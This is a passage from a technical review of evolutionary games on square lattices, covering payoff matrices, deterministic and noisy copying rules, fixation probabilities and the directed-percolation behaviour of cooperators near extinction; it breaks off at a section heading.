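# Evolutionary games on square lattices: how finite size and random fluctuations decide whether defection wins

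## The game, the grid and three ways for defection to win

Evolutionary game theory describes how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what others are doing. Players follow fixed strategies without reasoning and collect payoffs from games with one another. Strategies that earn high payoffs spread through reproduction or imitation. John Maynard Smith brought the approach from economics into biology in the 1970s. Biologists, economists and physicists have since used it mainly to study why helping survives when it leaves the helper worse off.

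Much of this work places the players on a square grid. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May let players on such a grid interact only with their neighbours and copy the most successful of them. Cooperators survived, although standard theory predicted that they would die out. They form compact clusters, and Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, point out that at least those in the interior of a cluster escape exploitation. Grids have had a reputation for sheltering cooperation ever since, but under many rules, and on many grids of modest size, defectors still take over every site. Whether they do depends on the payoffs, the copying rule, the number of sites and chance. Whether defection wins also depends on the definition of winning, and authors use at least three.

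### Two versions of the prisoner's dilemma

A cooperator (C) always helps its partners and a defector (D) never does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn a reward R each and two defectors earn P each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff), with T > R > P > S. A player therefore earns more by defecting against either kind of partner, although two cooperators each earn more than two defectors.

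In the donation game, the simplest version to explain, a cooperator gives up c so that its partner receives b, where b is larger than c. The entries below are payoffs to the row player.

| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| C | b − c | −c |
| D | b | 0 |

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, stress that under this matrix a player who switches from C to D gains the same amount, c, whatever the partner does. The cost-to-benefit ratio r = c/b alone then measures how hard the dilemma is.

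Physicists mostly use the weak prisoner's dilemma, which Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, took over from Nowak and May:

| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | b | 0 |

Here b is the temptation, a number above 1, not the benefit b of the donation game (some papers write T to avoid the clash). A cooperator who meets a defector earns 0, the same as a defector would in its place, so there is no sucker's loss. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) sorts games by two differences, u = T − R and v = S − P. The prisoner's dilemma has u > 0 and v < 0, while the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, has u > 0 and v > 0. The weak dilemma lies on the border between the two, at v = 0. It favors cooperators more than the donation game does, and a result for one may not hold for the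 other.

### Why defection wins without a grid

Take an infinitely large population in which anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, and let x be the fraction of cooperators. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, makes each strategy grow in proportion to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With two strategies it reads

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D),

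where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. For the two games this gives

donation game: f_C = bx − c and f_D = bx, so dx/dt = −c x(1 − x);

weak dilemma: f_C = x and f_D = bx, so dx/dt = −(b − 1) x²(1 − x).

Both right-hand sides are negative for every x between 0 and 1, so any initial share of defectors, however small, eventually eliminates the cooperators. In the donation game, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls exponentially at rate c. In the weak dilemma, cooperators eventually decline much more slowly, with x shrinking roughly as 1/((b − 1)t), because defectors have fewer and fewer cooperators to exploit.

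Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, list four assumptions behind the replicator equation: an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and growth linear in the payoff difference. Games on a lattice violate the assumption of random meetings, and if the lattice is finite, they also violate the assumption of an infinite population. Most copying rules violate linearity as well.

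### The lattice and one payoff count

A square lattice has L sites on a side and N = L × L sites in total, with one player on each. A player interacts with the four nearest sites in the von Neumann neighbourhood (k = 4) and with all eight surrounding sites in the Moore neighbourhood (k = 8). On a Moore lattice with plain borders, a player on an edge has five neighbours and a player in a corner has three. Most researchers therefore join the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom, forming a torus on which all sites are equivalent.

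Some researchers add up a player's payoffs over its k games and others average them. Maciejewski and colleagues show that when all players have the same number of neighbours, as they do here, this choice changes only how strongly payoffs influence copying, by a factor of k. On networks where the number of neighbours varies, it can reverse the conclusion.

In the weak dilemma on a torus with k = 4, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4b. Each of its four neighbours has three cooperating partners left and earns 3, and every other cooperator earns 4. At b = 1.2 the defector earns 4.8, the highest score on the lattice. If one neighbour copies it, each of the two defectors has only three cooperators left to exploit and earns 3b = 3.6, less than the 4 earned by a cooperator with no defecting neighbours. Defectors therefore reduce their own payoffs as they spread, which gives cooperators a chance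 on a grid.

Szabó and Tőke, like Nowak and May, also let every player play against itself, which adds 1 to each cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators then scores 5, so a lone defector, which scores 4b, has the top score only if b exceeds 5/4.

### Three rules for changing strategy

Under Nowak and May's rule, all players revise at the same moment, and each copies the strategy of the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself. The rule involves no randomness. In the example without self-play, the lone defector's 4.8 is the highest score available for its four neighbours to copy, so all four become defectors together.

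Szabó and Tőke's rule, pairwise comparison, is more forgiving. A randomly drawn player X looks at one random neighbour Y and copies it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(E_Y − E_X)/K)),

where E_X and E_Y are the two total payoffs and K is the noise. Consider the lone defector comparing itself with a cooperator next to it, who scored 1.8 less. At K = 0.1 the defector copies this worse-off neighbour about once in 66 million comparisons. At K = 0.5 it does so in 2.7 per cent of them, and at K = 10 in 45 per cent, close to a coin toss.

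Under the death-birth rule, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site with chances proportional to their fitness. Fitness is a baseline of 1 adjusted slightly by payoff, for instance exp(βE), where E is the payoff and β is the strength of selection, the inverse of the noise K. The dead player's score does not matter. If a neighbour of the lone defector dies, the defector competes with three cooperators who scored 4 each. It would win the site with probability 0.25 without selection, and it wins with probability 0.2515 at β = 0.01 and b = 1.2. Theorists call the limit of small β weak selection, and they can obtain exact results there.

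### Why a population that only copies ends uniform

Under all three rules, players copy only strategies that someone nearby already has, so a strategy that dies out cannot return. All-C and all-D are therefore absorbing states, which the population can enter but never leave.

On a finite lattice, the population eventually reaches one of the two uniform states with probability 1. Under pairwise comparison with K above zero, any defector in a mixed population might be copied by its neighbours, then by their neighbours, and so on, until N − 1 copying events have covered the torus. Each event has a probability of at least q/(kN), where 1/N is the chance that the right player is chosen to update, 1/k is the chance that it looks at the right neighbour, and q is the smallest copying probability that the payoffs allow. The whole sequence therefore has a probability of at least ε = (q/(kN))^(N−1),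 which is tiny but positive. After m blocks of N − 1 updates, the population is still mixed with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which goes to zero as m grows. The same argument works starting from a cooperator, so both uniform states can be reached from every mixture. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, give the general condition. If at least one player's lineage can spread to the whole population through some sequence of replacements that is possible in every state, then the two uniform states are absorbing and all others are transient.

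Copying the best neighbour does not meet this requirement, because nothing in it happens by chance. A lattice of N sites has 2^N configurations, so a deterministic rule must eventually return to one it has already visited and then repeat. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) also finds that, for all but a few isolated values of b, the population settles into a fixed pattern or a cycle. For example, with self-play and b below 5/4, a lone defector outscores its four neighbours (4b against 4) and keeps defecting, while each neighbour can see a cooperator with 5 and keeps cooperating, so the pattern never changes. Pairwise comparison at exactly K = 0 loses the guarantee too, since no player ever copies a lower-scoring one.

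*Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) notes that the time a system takes to become uniform grows very rapidly with its size, and that even a small rate of mutation stops the uniform states from being final. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) shows two cases on a 100 × 100 torus, with death-birth updating and the weak dilemma at temptation 1.7. At β = 0.01 the lattice behaves much as if payoffs did not matter and quickly becomes uniform. At β = 0.1 cooperators and defectors settle into a mixture that fluctuates about a steady level. This mixture is quasi-stationary, meaning that in theory it must end, but on a large lattice that may take too long for anyone to see.

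### What it means to say that defection wins

Defection wins most literally by takeover, when the lattice ends in all-D. Researchers measure this by counting the runs that finish there, which doesn't measure how long the runs took. All-D is absorbing on any lattice where players only copy one another, though clusters of cooperators can keep the population away from it for longer than anyone runs the simulation. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026), which reports simulations on a square lattice, is therefore loosely worded when it says that spatial structure "eliminates the full-defection absorbing state". If the temptation is high enough, cooperators die out even on very large lattices, with no rare fluctuation needed.

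Other authors look at the long-lived mixture, and say that a lattice favours defection when it holds fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population playing the same game. This cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where the replicator equation already leaves no cooperators. It can happen in a game like snowdrift, where the same equation settles at a cooperator fraction of v/(u + v), and Maciejewski and colleagues mention that spatial structure may harm cooperation there. Defectors need not be close to takeover, or even in the majority. If u = 0.25 and v = 0.75, the well-mixed population has 75 per cent cooperators, so a lattice with 60 per cent counts as favouring defection.

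Mathematicians usually mean something different, based on the fate of a single cooperator in a population of defectors. Its fixation probability, ρ_C, is the chance that its descendants take over every site. They compare this with the chance if payoffs had no influence. In that case, all N players eventually descend from just one of the original N. On a torus no site has an advantage over another, so each original player has the same chance, 1/N, of being that ancestor. A lone cooperator therefore takes over with probability 1/N, which is one in 100 on a 10 × 10 lattice and one in 10,000 on a 100 × 100 lattice, and n cooperators do so with probability n/N. Where sites are unequal, the chance depends on the starting site, but Wang and colleagues note that it is still 1/N if the starting site is random.

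*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) defines selection as favouring cooperation if giving payoffs a small influence raises the cooperators' fixation probability, ρ_C, above the neutral value of 1/N, and as favouring defection if it lowers ρ_C below 1/N.

Selection can favour cooperation by this test even though most lone cooperators die out. If selection doubles ρ_C to 2/N on a 10 × 10 lattice, for example, 98 of every 100 lone cooperators still die out and leave all-D behind. Applying the test by simulation also takes many runs. Distinguishing a ρ_C of 0.011 from the neutral 0.010 with a standard error of 0.0003 takes about 100,000 runs, which is one reason exact formulas are worth deriving.

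A low ρ_C does not necessarily mean that a lone defector does well among cooperators. *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model* (2023) compares each strategy's fixation probability with the neutral value and points out that selection can favour both strategies or oppose both. Selection fully favours a strategy only when its fixation probability is above the neutral value and the other strategy's is below it. This complication does not arise in the donation game on regular graphs under weak selection. Chen and colleagues found that swapping all cooperators and defectors in this case leaves the critical ratio b/c unchanged, so whatever pushes a lone cooperator's fixation probability below 1/N raises a lone defector's above it.

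Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, use a stricter standard for the stability of a resident strategy in a finite population. Residents must be fitter than the invaders, and the invaders' fixation probability must be below its neutral value. A strategy that meets both conditions can still be replaced by chance, and this is not rare on a small lattice.

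## Copying the best neighbour: the deterministic lattice of Nowak and May

In Nowak and May's 1992 model, only the starting pattern can be random. Each player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and itself, and then all players update simultaneously, each copying the highest scorer among its nine opponents. Nowak and Sigmund (1999) point out in *Games on Grids* that a player's next strategy depends on the whole 5 × 5 square around it, because its neighbours' scores depend on their own neighbours.

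Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain how to repeat the original runs on a 200 × 200 lattice with plain borders, starting with 90 per cent cooperators placed at random and a temptation b of 1.85. The cooperators' share falls to about 0.318 and stays near that level, while clusters of both strategies grow, collide and break apart.

### Why the outcome changes in steps

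With self-play, a cooperator scores m, the number of cooperators (from 1 to 9) among the nine players it meets. A defector with n cooperating neighbours scores nb. Only the ranking of these scores matters, so raising b changes nothing until some defector's nb overtakes some cooperator's m, which happens at b = m/n. Burovski, Malyutin and Shchur (2018), in *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices*, list the fourteen fractions from 9/8 to 2 at which this can occur. From a given start, the lattice evolves identically for every b between two consecutive fractions, so the share of cooperators changes with b only in steps.

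The fate of one defector in a sea of cooperators, worked out by hand, shows some of the steps:

| Temptation b | What a lone defector becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9/8 | stays alone for ever |
| 9/8 to 7/5 | alternates between 1 and 9 defectors |
| 7/5 to 8/5 | repeats a cycle of 1, 9 and 5 defectors |
| 8/5 to 9/5 | grows to a 3 × 3 block and stops |
| 9/5 to 2 | keeps spreading |

At the first threshold, the defector's score of 8b passes 9, the score of a cooperator with no defector nearby, and all eight neighbours switch to defection at once. The four defectors at the corners of the resulting 3×3 block each have only five cooperators to exploit, so they score 5b. When b is below 7/5, this is less than the scores of 7 and 8 among cooperators just outside the block, so all eight neighbours return to cooperation and leave the original defector alone.

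### The mixture near 32 per cent

When b is between 9/5 and 2, each strategy can invade the other. On a straight front, a cooperator at the edge scores 6 (from itself, two players beside it and three behind), while the defector facing it exploits three cooperators and scores 3b. As long as b is below 2, the defectors at the edge switch to cooperation, and the cooperators' front advances by one site per step. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b, which is more than the 9 of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators once b passes 9/5. A large block of defectors therefore grows at its corners while its sides retreat.

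Burovski and colleagues found that on a 30 × 30 lattice with b in this window, all 900 players kept switching strategy, about once every four steps. In the six intervals of b between 4/3 and 9/5, the number of players who switched ranged from 7 to 233. Nowak and May calculated that the cooperators' share approaches 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.3178, in the very large symmetric pattern that grows from a single defector. Nowak and Sigmund report that random starts settle near the same share.

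On a finite lattice this mixture must eventually settle into a cycle or a fixed pattern. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* reports simulations at b = 1.951 in which a 20 × 20 lattice began to cycle within hundreds to thousands of steps and a 30 × 30 lattice within millions to tens of millions. One run on a 40 × 40 lattice had not visibly repeated after 100 million steps. At b = 1.751, just below the window, size hardly matters. A 400 × 400 lattice entered its cycle at step 82, with defectors confined to thin lines between blocks of cooperators.

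Inside the window, the lattice is mostly defectors once it reaches its cycle. A single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice produces the kaleidoscope of symmetric patterns for which the 1992 paper became known. These patterns keep changing for just over a billion steps, after which sixteen clusters of six cooperators rotate in place for ever, occupying 96 of the 9,801 sites, a little under 1 per cent. The well-known 32 per cent is thus the share of cooperators during a transient, although on a large lattice with an irregular start the transient may last too long for anyone to see it end.

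### A block of nine cooperators

Dropping self-play takes one point from every cooperator, so each threshold m/n moves down to (m − 1)/n. The threshold at which defectors' corners start to grow falls from 9/5 to 8/5, and the one at which cooperators' fronts stop falls from 2 (that is, 6/3) to 5/3. The irregular window shrinks to the range from 8/5 to 5/3, and *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* gives the same range. The claim that cooperation survives at b = 1.85 is therefore true with self-play but mostly false without it.

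Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, works without self-play and starts from the 3 × 3 block of cooperators in a sea of defectors. The scores, with the block in the middle, are:

```
 b   2b   3b   2b    b
2b    3    5    3   2b
3b    5    8    5   3b
2b    3    5    3   2b
 b   2b   3b   2b    b
```

In a 3×3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, the centre cooperator scores 8, the four at the sides 5 and the four at the corners 3. The highest-scoring defectors, which face the middle of a side, score 3b. If 3b is less than 5, those defectors and the ones next to them switch, because each has a neighbouring cooperator that scores more than any defector in its neighbourhood. The block grows from 9 sites to 21 in one step, or to 25 if b is also below 3/2, when the defectors diagonally outside the corners switch as well.

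If b lies between 5/3 and 8/3, the block does not change. No defector switches, since 3b is now above 5. No cooperator switches either, because all eight on the rim neighbour the centre, whose score of 8 is still above 3b. If b is above 8/3, the rim defects and the centre follows one step later. Any isolated solid rectangle at least three sites wide behaves the same way, because every player on its edge touches someone who scores 8.

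A straight front of cooperators advances under the same condition, 5 > 3b, and this extends to games with a nonzero sucker's payoff S. An edge cooperator then earns 5 + 3S, so the front advances if b is below S + 5/3. EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's collection of interactive tutorials, gives this as the rough limit for the survival of cooperators under deterministic copying. In a true prisoner's dilemma S is below 0 on this scale, which lowers the limit to about 1.57 when S = −0.1.

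### What happens at 5/3

Segovia-Martin ran this version 1,000 times for each value of b, on a 100 × 100 torus where every player was initially equally likely to cooperate or defect. Each run lasted 100 steps. The table gives the averages at the end of the runs and the number of cooperator clusters per run that had not changed since the previous step.

| Temptation b | Position among the thresholds | Share of cooperators | Unchanged clusters per run |
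|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 3/2 to 8/5 | 0.883 | 0.004 |
| 1.60 | exactly 8/5 | 0.430 | 0 |
| 1.65 and 1.66 | 8/5 to 5/3 | 0.209 | 0 |
| 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70 | 5/3 to 7/4 | 0.00022 | 0.226 |
| 1.75 | exactly 7/4 | 0.000064 | 0.068 |
| 1.80 to 1.95 | 7/4 to 2 | 0.000047 | 0.050 |
| 2.00 | exactly 2 | 0.0000078 | 0.008 |

Values of b within the same interval necessarily give identical results. At a value exactly on a threshold, a defector and a cooperator can tie. At b = 1.40, cooperators' share of the sites is 0.824, lower than at 1.35 (0.873) and at 1.45 (0.880). Roca and colleagues had already reported an anomaly at this value. The share can also rise with b, as it does from 0.882 at b = 1.15 to 0.903 at b = 1.30.

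When b exceeds 5/3, cooperators survive only in solid rectangles at least three sites wide, and three quarters of these are 3 × 3 blocks. Stray cooperators nearby can destroy a block in the first few steps, because a defector that touches both the block and the strays may have five cooperating neighbours, and its payoff of 5b then exceeds the 8 earned at the block's centre. Raising b past 7/4 cuts the number of surviving blocks by more than three quarters, even though an isolated block is as safe at 1.9 as at 1.7. Above 7/4 a defector with four cooperating neighbours outscores a cooperator with seven, so fewer blocks survive the initial disorder.

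Segovia-Martin calls the collapse near 5/3 "kinetic rather than critical". In this account, the irregular shapes that contain most of the cooperators below the threshold fail, while rectangles keep their ability to grow, and growth slows as v = 5 − 3b approaches zero. The table partly supports this. Between b = 1.55 and b = 1.65 the share of cooperators falls from 0.88 to 0.21 while the 3 × 3 block still grows, so something else must cause the fall. The likely cause is the threshold at 8/5, above which a defector with five cooperating neighbours outscores every cooperator on the lattice.

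The account fails for the second and much larger fall, from 0.209 at b = 1.66 to 0.00022 at b = 1.67. Only one comparison changes its result between these values, that of 5 with 3b, which decides whether the block grows. The rectangles do lose their capacity to grow at this point, and so does every straight front. Also, v is the margin by which an edge cooperator outscores the defector opposite, not a speed, and under a rule that copies the best, a margin of 0.02 works as well as a margin of 2. In Segovia-Martin's own data, the results at 1.65 and 1.66 agree to the last digit although v falls from 0.05 to 0.02. "Critical" would also be the wrong word for the collapse, because it is a jump in a deterministic rule, with no gradual approach to it inside the interval.

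The paper's argument about the role of rare seeds is sounder than the rest, and it is the part that involves lattice size. At b = 1.67, a share of 0.00022 on 10,000 sites is an average of about two cooperators per run, but no run contains just two. With an average of 0.226 blocks per run, roughly one run in four or five keeps a block of nine or more cooperators, and the rest end in all-D.

If blocks form independently at a constant rate per site, their number in a run follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation would be 0.475, and the simulations gave 0.485. The chance that a lattice of N sites ends with no cooperators is then about exp(−0.226 N/10,000):

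- On a 20 × 20 lattice it is 99 per cent.
- On a 100 × 100 lattice it is 80 per cent.
- On a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice, which would hold about 23 blocks, it is practically zero.

The average share of cooperators is 0.02 per cent in all three cases, but nearly every run on the small lattice ends in all-D and no run on the large one does. The average alone therefore does not show the effect of lattice size. Size may matter even below b = 5/3. At b = 1.65 the share has a mean of 0.209 and a standard deviation of 0.140 across runs, so up to three runs in ten could have lost every cooperator.

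Segovia-Martin also ran the game on random networks in which every player has eight neighbours but neighbourhoods hardly overlap. Cooperators there start to decline at a much lower temptation, b = 1.15. At b = 1.80, they still make up a share of about 0.004 on the networks, some 80 times their share on the lattice. The typical surviving cluster is a star, one cooperator with its eight cooperating neighbours, and nearly three clusters of this general kind remain in each run. On both structures, the surviving clusters contain a player whose neighbours all cooperate and who therefore scores 8. A star and a 3 × 3 block both need only nine cooperators in the right places, but far fewer such clusters survive on the lattice at this temptation.

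### One player at a time

All these results assume that players revise their strategies simultaneously. In 1993 Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that social systems seldom have a global clock, though they allowed that seasons can synchronise reproduction in some organisms. They repeated the kaleidoscope on a 99 × 99 lattice with one defector in the middle, but let at most one randomly chosen player revise at a time, using up-to-date scores. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. They reported the same outcome whenever the initial lattice contained at least one defector.

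The straight front between cooperators and defectors shows why the timing of updates matters. At b = 1.85 with self-play, in the same window as the kaleidoscope, a defector on the front scores 5.55 and switches because a neighbouring cooperator scores 6. If every defector on the front switches together, the front advances. If one switches alone, it becomes an outpost with three cooperators behind it and a score of 4. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperators to exploit and score 7.4, while the best-scoring cooperator next to the outpost has 7. The outpost therefore goes back to defecting at its next turn, unless something nearby has changed first. Cooperators can hold such a front but cannot advance it for good, while defectors still spread from their corners, where they score 5b = 9.25. The outposts become safe when b is below 7/4, because 4b is then below 7.

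Huberman and Glance also had players revise one at a time on the basis of old scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperators survived. Synchronous updating is thus not the only thing that can preserve the mixture of cooperators and defectors, and players who act on outdated information are at least as plausible as players who all act at the same time.

In 1996 Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle kept the simultaneous rule and added three kinds of mistakes. In one version players sometimes chose a strategy at random, in another they sometimes failed to revise, and in the third some cooperators switched to defection after revising. They found that cooperation vanishes if about 15 per cent of the players are out of step. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm ran similar tests in *Robustness and fragility* (2024), a later chapter of their textbook, on an 81 × 81 lattice at b = 1.85. When 4 per cent of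 revisions were random, the cooperators' share dropped from 32 to about 15 per cent. When 5 per cent were random, it dropped to 3 per cent, and the random choices alone would account for 2.5 percentage points of that.

Their chapter names two further changes that end cooperation at b = 1.85, and the payoffs at the front explain both. If players do not play against themselves, an edge cooperator scores 5 against an edge defector's 5.55, and the front stops. If two defectors earn 0.1 each instead of 0, an edge defector receives this payoff six times, once from itself, and scores 6.15 against the cooperator's 6. In both cases a few of the initial clusters may survive, as the 3 × 3 block does, until a small amount of noise breaks them up. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports an earlier finding that the weak dilemma behaves like a proper one as long as the difference is very small. The two results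 are compatible, because at b = 1.85 the payoff for mutual defection stops the front only if it exceeds 0.075.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May had argued since 1994 that the critics tested only a small part of the model, and in *Robustness of cooperation* (1996) they defended the original result against these objections. At lower temptations, cooperators survive whether sites update together or one at a time. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm confirmed this at b = 1.3 with all the changes applied at once: 5 per cent random choices, no self-play, one revision at a time, and a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection. Cooperators started with 25 per cent of the sites and ended with more than half. The payoffs at the front are consistent with this result. A cooperator at the edge scores 5, compared with 4.4 for a defector there. A lone cooperator just ahead of the front has a cooperating neighbour that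 scores 6 and no defecting neighbour that scores above 5.6, so it remains a cooperator.

Both sides were right about the temptation values they examined. Huberman and Glance showed that the most striking result of the 1992 paper, the endless mixture of cooperators and defectors for temptations between 9/5 and 2, depends on all sites updating at the same time. They also concluded that cooperation on a lattice in general depends on simultaneous updating, but they did not show this.

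Nowak and his colleagues then generalised the rule of copying the best. In their version, as Nowak and Sigmund describe it, each player in the neighbourhood takes over a site with a probability proportional to its score raised to the power m. A very large m gives back the original rule, m = 1 makes the probabilities proportional to the scores, and m = 0 ignores the scores. At m = 1, cooperators survived over a wider range of b when players revised one at a time than when all revised together, though the range was small in both cases. Under the original rule, revising together favours cooperators at large b.

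In some of these runs the cooperators died out even though their average payoff was higher than the defectors' throughout. The average includes cooperators deep inside clusters and defectors with no cooperators left to exploit, but neither group affects the boundary, where defectors next to cooperators earned more.

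## Copying with errors on a very large lattice: where cooperators die out

The frozen blocks and repeating cycles of the deterministic lattice disappear when players revise one at a time and sometimes copy a neighbour who did worse. These errors eventually break up any pattern that needs error-free copying to survive, and the share of cooperators settles at a level that does not depend on the starting pattern.

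In 1998 Szabó and Tőke measured that level for pairwise comparison, in which a player compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour. They used the weak dilemma with self-play, four neighbours, noise K below 1 and tori of 200 to 1,000 sites on a side. They needed the largest lattices when one strategy was close to extinction, where the statistical error was greatest.

### Two thresholds and the mixture between them

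Szabó and Tőke found two thresholds for the temptation b. Cooperators take over the lattice below the lower threshold, however the defectors are arranged at the start. Defectors take over above the upper threshold, and the two strategies coexist in between. At K = 0.5 the thresholds are 1.2687 and 1.6644. At K = 0.1 the upper threshold is 1.8472, and cooperators hold 51.5 per cent of the sites when b = 1.4.

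A lone defector scores 4b and each of its neighbours scores 4, so the defector does better whenever b is above 1. Two defectors side by side score only 3b each. If b is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 scored by the cooperators around them, so one of the two soon returns to cooperation, leaving a single defector that is sometimes one site away from where it started. Small gangs of defectors wander over the lattice at random in this way. Two gangs that meet tend to merge, and now and then a gang splits or its last member copies a cooperator by mistake. Below the lower threshold, gangs merge and vanish faster than they split, and the lattice ends in all-C. In the deterministic model the same defectors stay in place forever, so here noise helps cooperators clear the lattice of defectors.

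Most of this range depends on self-play. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the thresholds without self-play at K = 0.4 as 0.9520 and 1.0728. The lower one is outside the prisoner's dilemma, so at this noise level cooperators never take over when b exceeds 1. They die out once the temptation is 7.3 per cent above the reward for mutual cooperation. The extra point that self-play gives each cooperator is a large advantage. At b = 1 it produces the same payoffs as a donation game in which helping a partner earns the helper a quarter of the benefit, rather than having a cost.

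With eight neighbours and self-play, Szabó and Tőke found that the upper threshold was below 1.4 at K = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. In Nowak and May's deterministic version, cooperators survive in large numbers up to b = 2, but random updating breaks up the straight fronts along which they advance.

### Extinction as the end of an epidemic

Near the upper threshold, the last cooperators live in small colonies scattered among defectors. Each colony constantly moves and changes size and shape as players at its edge switch strategies. It can split in two, merge with another colony or die out. A new colony cannot arise in an area where everyone defects, because players only copy one another.

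An infectious disease without immunity behaves in the same way, with cooperators corresponding to infected individuals. Hinrichsen (2000), in *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, describes the general process using particles that vanish, move, produce offspring and merge, but never appear spontaneously. If offspring are too rare, the particles die out; otherwise they reach a steady density, because crowding leads to more mergers. Physicists call this process directed percolation. Broadbent and Hammersley introduced it in 1957 as a model of fluid flowing in only one direction through a random medium. In the epidemic version, that direction is time.

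Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured in the early 1980s that many different models share the behaviour of directed percolation near their thresholds. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) lists four conditions:

- The model passes continuously into a unique absorbing state.
- A single positive quantity, such as a density, describes the transition.
- Interactions have a short range.
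- There are no special features such as extra symmetries or permanent random differences between sites.

Nobody had proved the conjecture by then, though numerical evidence strongly supported it.

The lattice game clearly meets the last three conditions. The density of cooperators alone describes the transition, players interact only with neighbours, all sites are alike, and the payoffs treat the two strategies differently. Whether the game meets the first condition is less clear, because it has two absorbing states, all cooperators and all defectors. Szabó and Tőke called this a curiosity of the model and relied on their measurements.

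Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, explain why the second absorbing state does no harm. They derive an equation for the local density of cooperators, ρ, directly from the copying rule. For a game between two players its leading terms are

∂ρ/∂t = g₁ρ − |g₂|ρ² + D∇²ρ + σ√ρ η.

The first term is the growth or decline of rare cooperators, the second is the effect of crowding, and the third is the spread of cooperators to neighbouring areas. The last is random noise η, whose strength goes to zero with the density, so noise cannot bring cooperators back to an area that has none. This is the standard equation of directed percolation. All-C is also absorbing, but it is unstable when the temptation exceeds the reward, because a few introduced defectors multiply. Only one absorbing state, all-D, therefore affects a population in which cooperators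 are about to die out.

They tested the prediction on triangular lattices of up to 4,096 × 4,096 sites, where each player has six neighbours. They fixed the temptation at 1.1 and the noise K at 1, and varied the sucker's payoff S. Each of the 460 million runs started with a single cooperator among defectors. At the threshold, S = 0.0375, the probability that any cooperators remained after t steps fell as t to the power −0.44 ± 0.01. Directed percolation predicts an exponent of −0.4505, and a theory that ignores spatial structure predicts −1. A game played in groups of three gave −0.45.

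With S above 0, this is a snowdrift game. At the threshold where cooperators die out on the lattice, a well-mixed population with the same payoffs would still have about 27 per cent cooperators.

### The power law near the threshold

Directed percolation predicts how fast cooperators become rare as b approaches the upper threshold b₂. Their share c follows

c ∝ (b₂ − b)^β,

with β about 0.58 on any two-dimensional lattice. Szabó and Tőke measured 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. The defectors' share should follow the same law near the lower threshold, and at K = 0.5 they measured 0.62 ± 0.05 there. At K = 0.1 they saw no power law at the lower threshold. They put this down to the rates at which gangs of defectors move, split and vanish, which at low noise depend on b in a strongly non-linear way.

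Two other quantities grow without limit near the threshold. The correlation length measures how far apart two players can be and still have related strategies, and it sets the width of the empty gaps between colonies. The relaxation time measures how long the lattice takes to settle. Hinrichsen's review gives these exponents for directed percolation:

| Quantity | How it depends on the distance Δ from the threshold | Exponent in two dimensions | Exponent if space is ignored |
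|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rare strategy | Δ^β | 0.584 | 1 |
| Correlation length | Δ^(−ν⊥) | 0.734 | 1/2 |
| Relaxation time | Δ^(−ν∥) | 1.295 | 1 |

These numbers determine how large a lattice must be to approximate an infinite one. Its side must be much longer than the correlation length, and the simulation must run for much longer than the relaxation time. Going ten times closer to the threshold makes the correlation length 5.4 times longer and the relaxation time 20 times longer. The lattice then needs 29 times as many sites, and a simulation that updates all of them takes nearly 600 times as much computation. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007) mentions runs of several weeks on a personal computer to measure a share of about 1 per cent accurately.

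Theorists have tried to avoid this work with cluster approximations. The simplest, the pair approximation, follows the frequencies of the neighbouring pairs CC, CD and DD and treats everything beyond a pair as independent. Larger versions follow the patterns on blocks of four, six or nine sites. Szabó and Tőke's six-site version needs 20 parameters. The larger versions agree well with simulations in the middle of the coexistence range.

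Near the threshold, approximations based on blocks of fixed size go wrong, even about the type of transition. For Szabó and Tőke's model at K = 0.1, the four-site and six-site versions predict that c falls to zero linearly, which would mean β = 1, and the five-site version predicts a sudden jump. At K = 0.4 without self-play, the nine-site version puts the upper threshold at 1.0661, close to the simulated 1.0728, but again predicts a linear fall. No such approximation can give the right exponent, because the gaps between the last colonies become far wider than any block, and whether cooperators survive depends on how often colonies meet across those gaps.

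### A cost of two per cent

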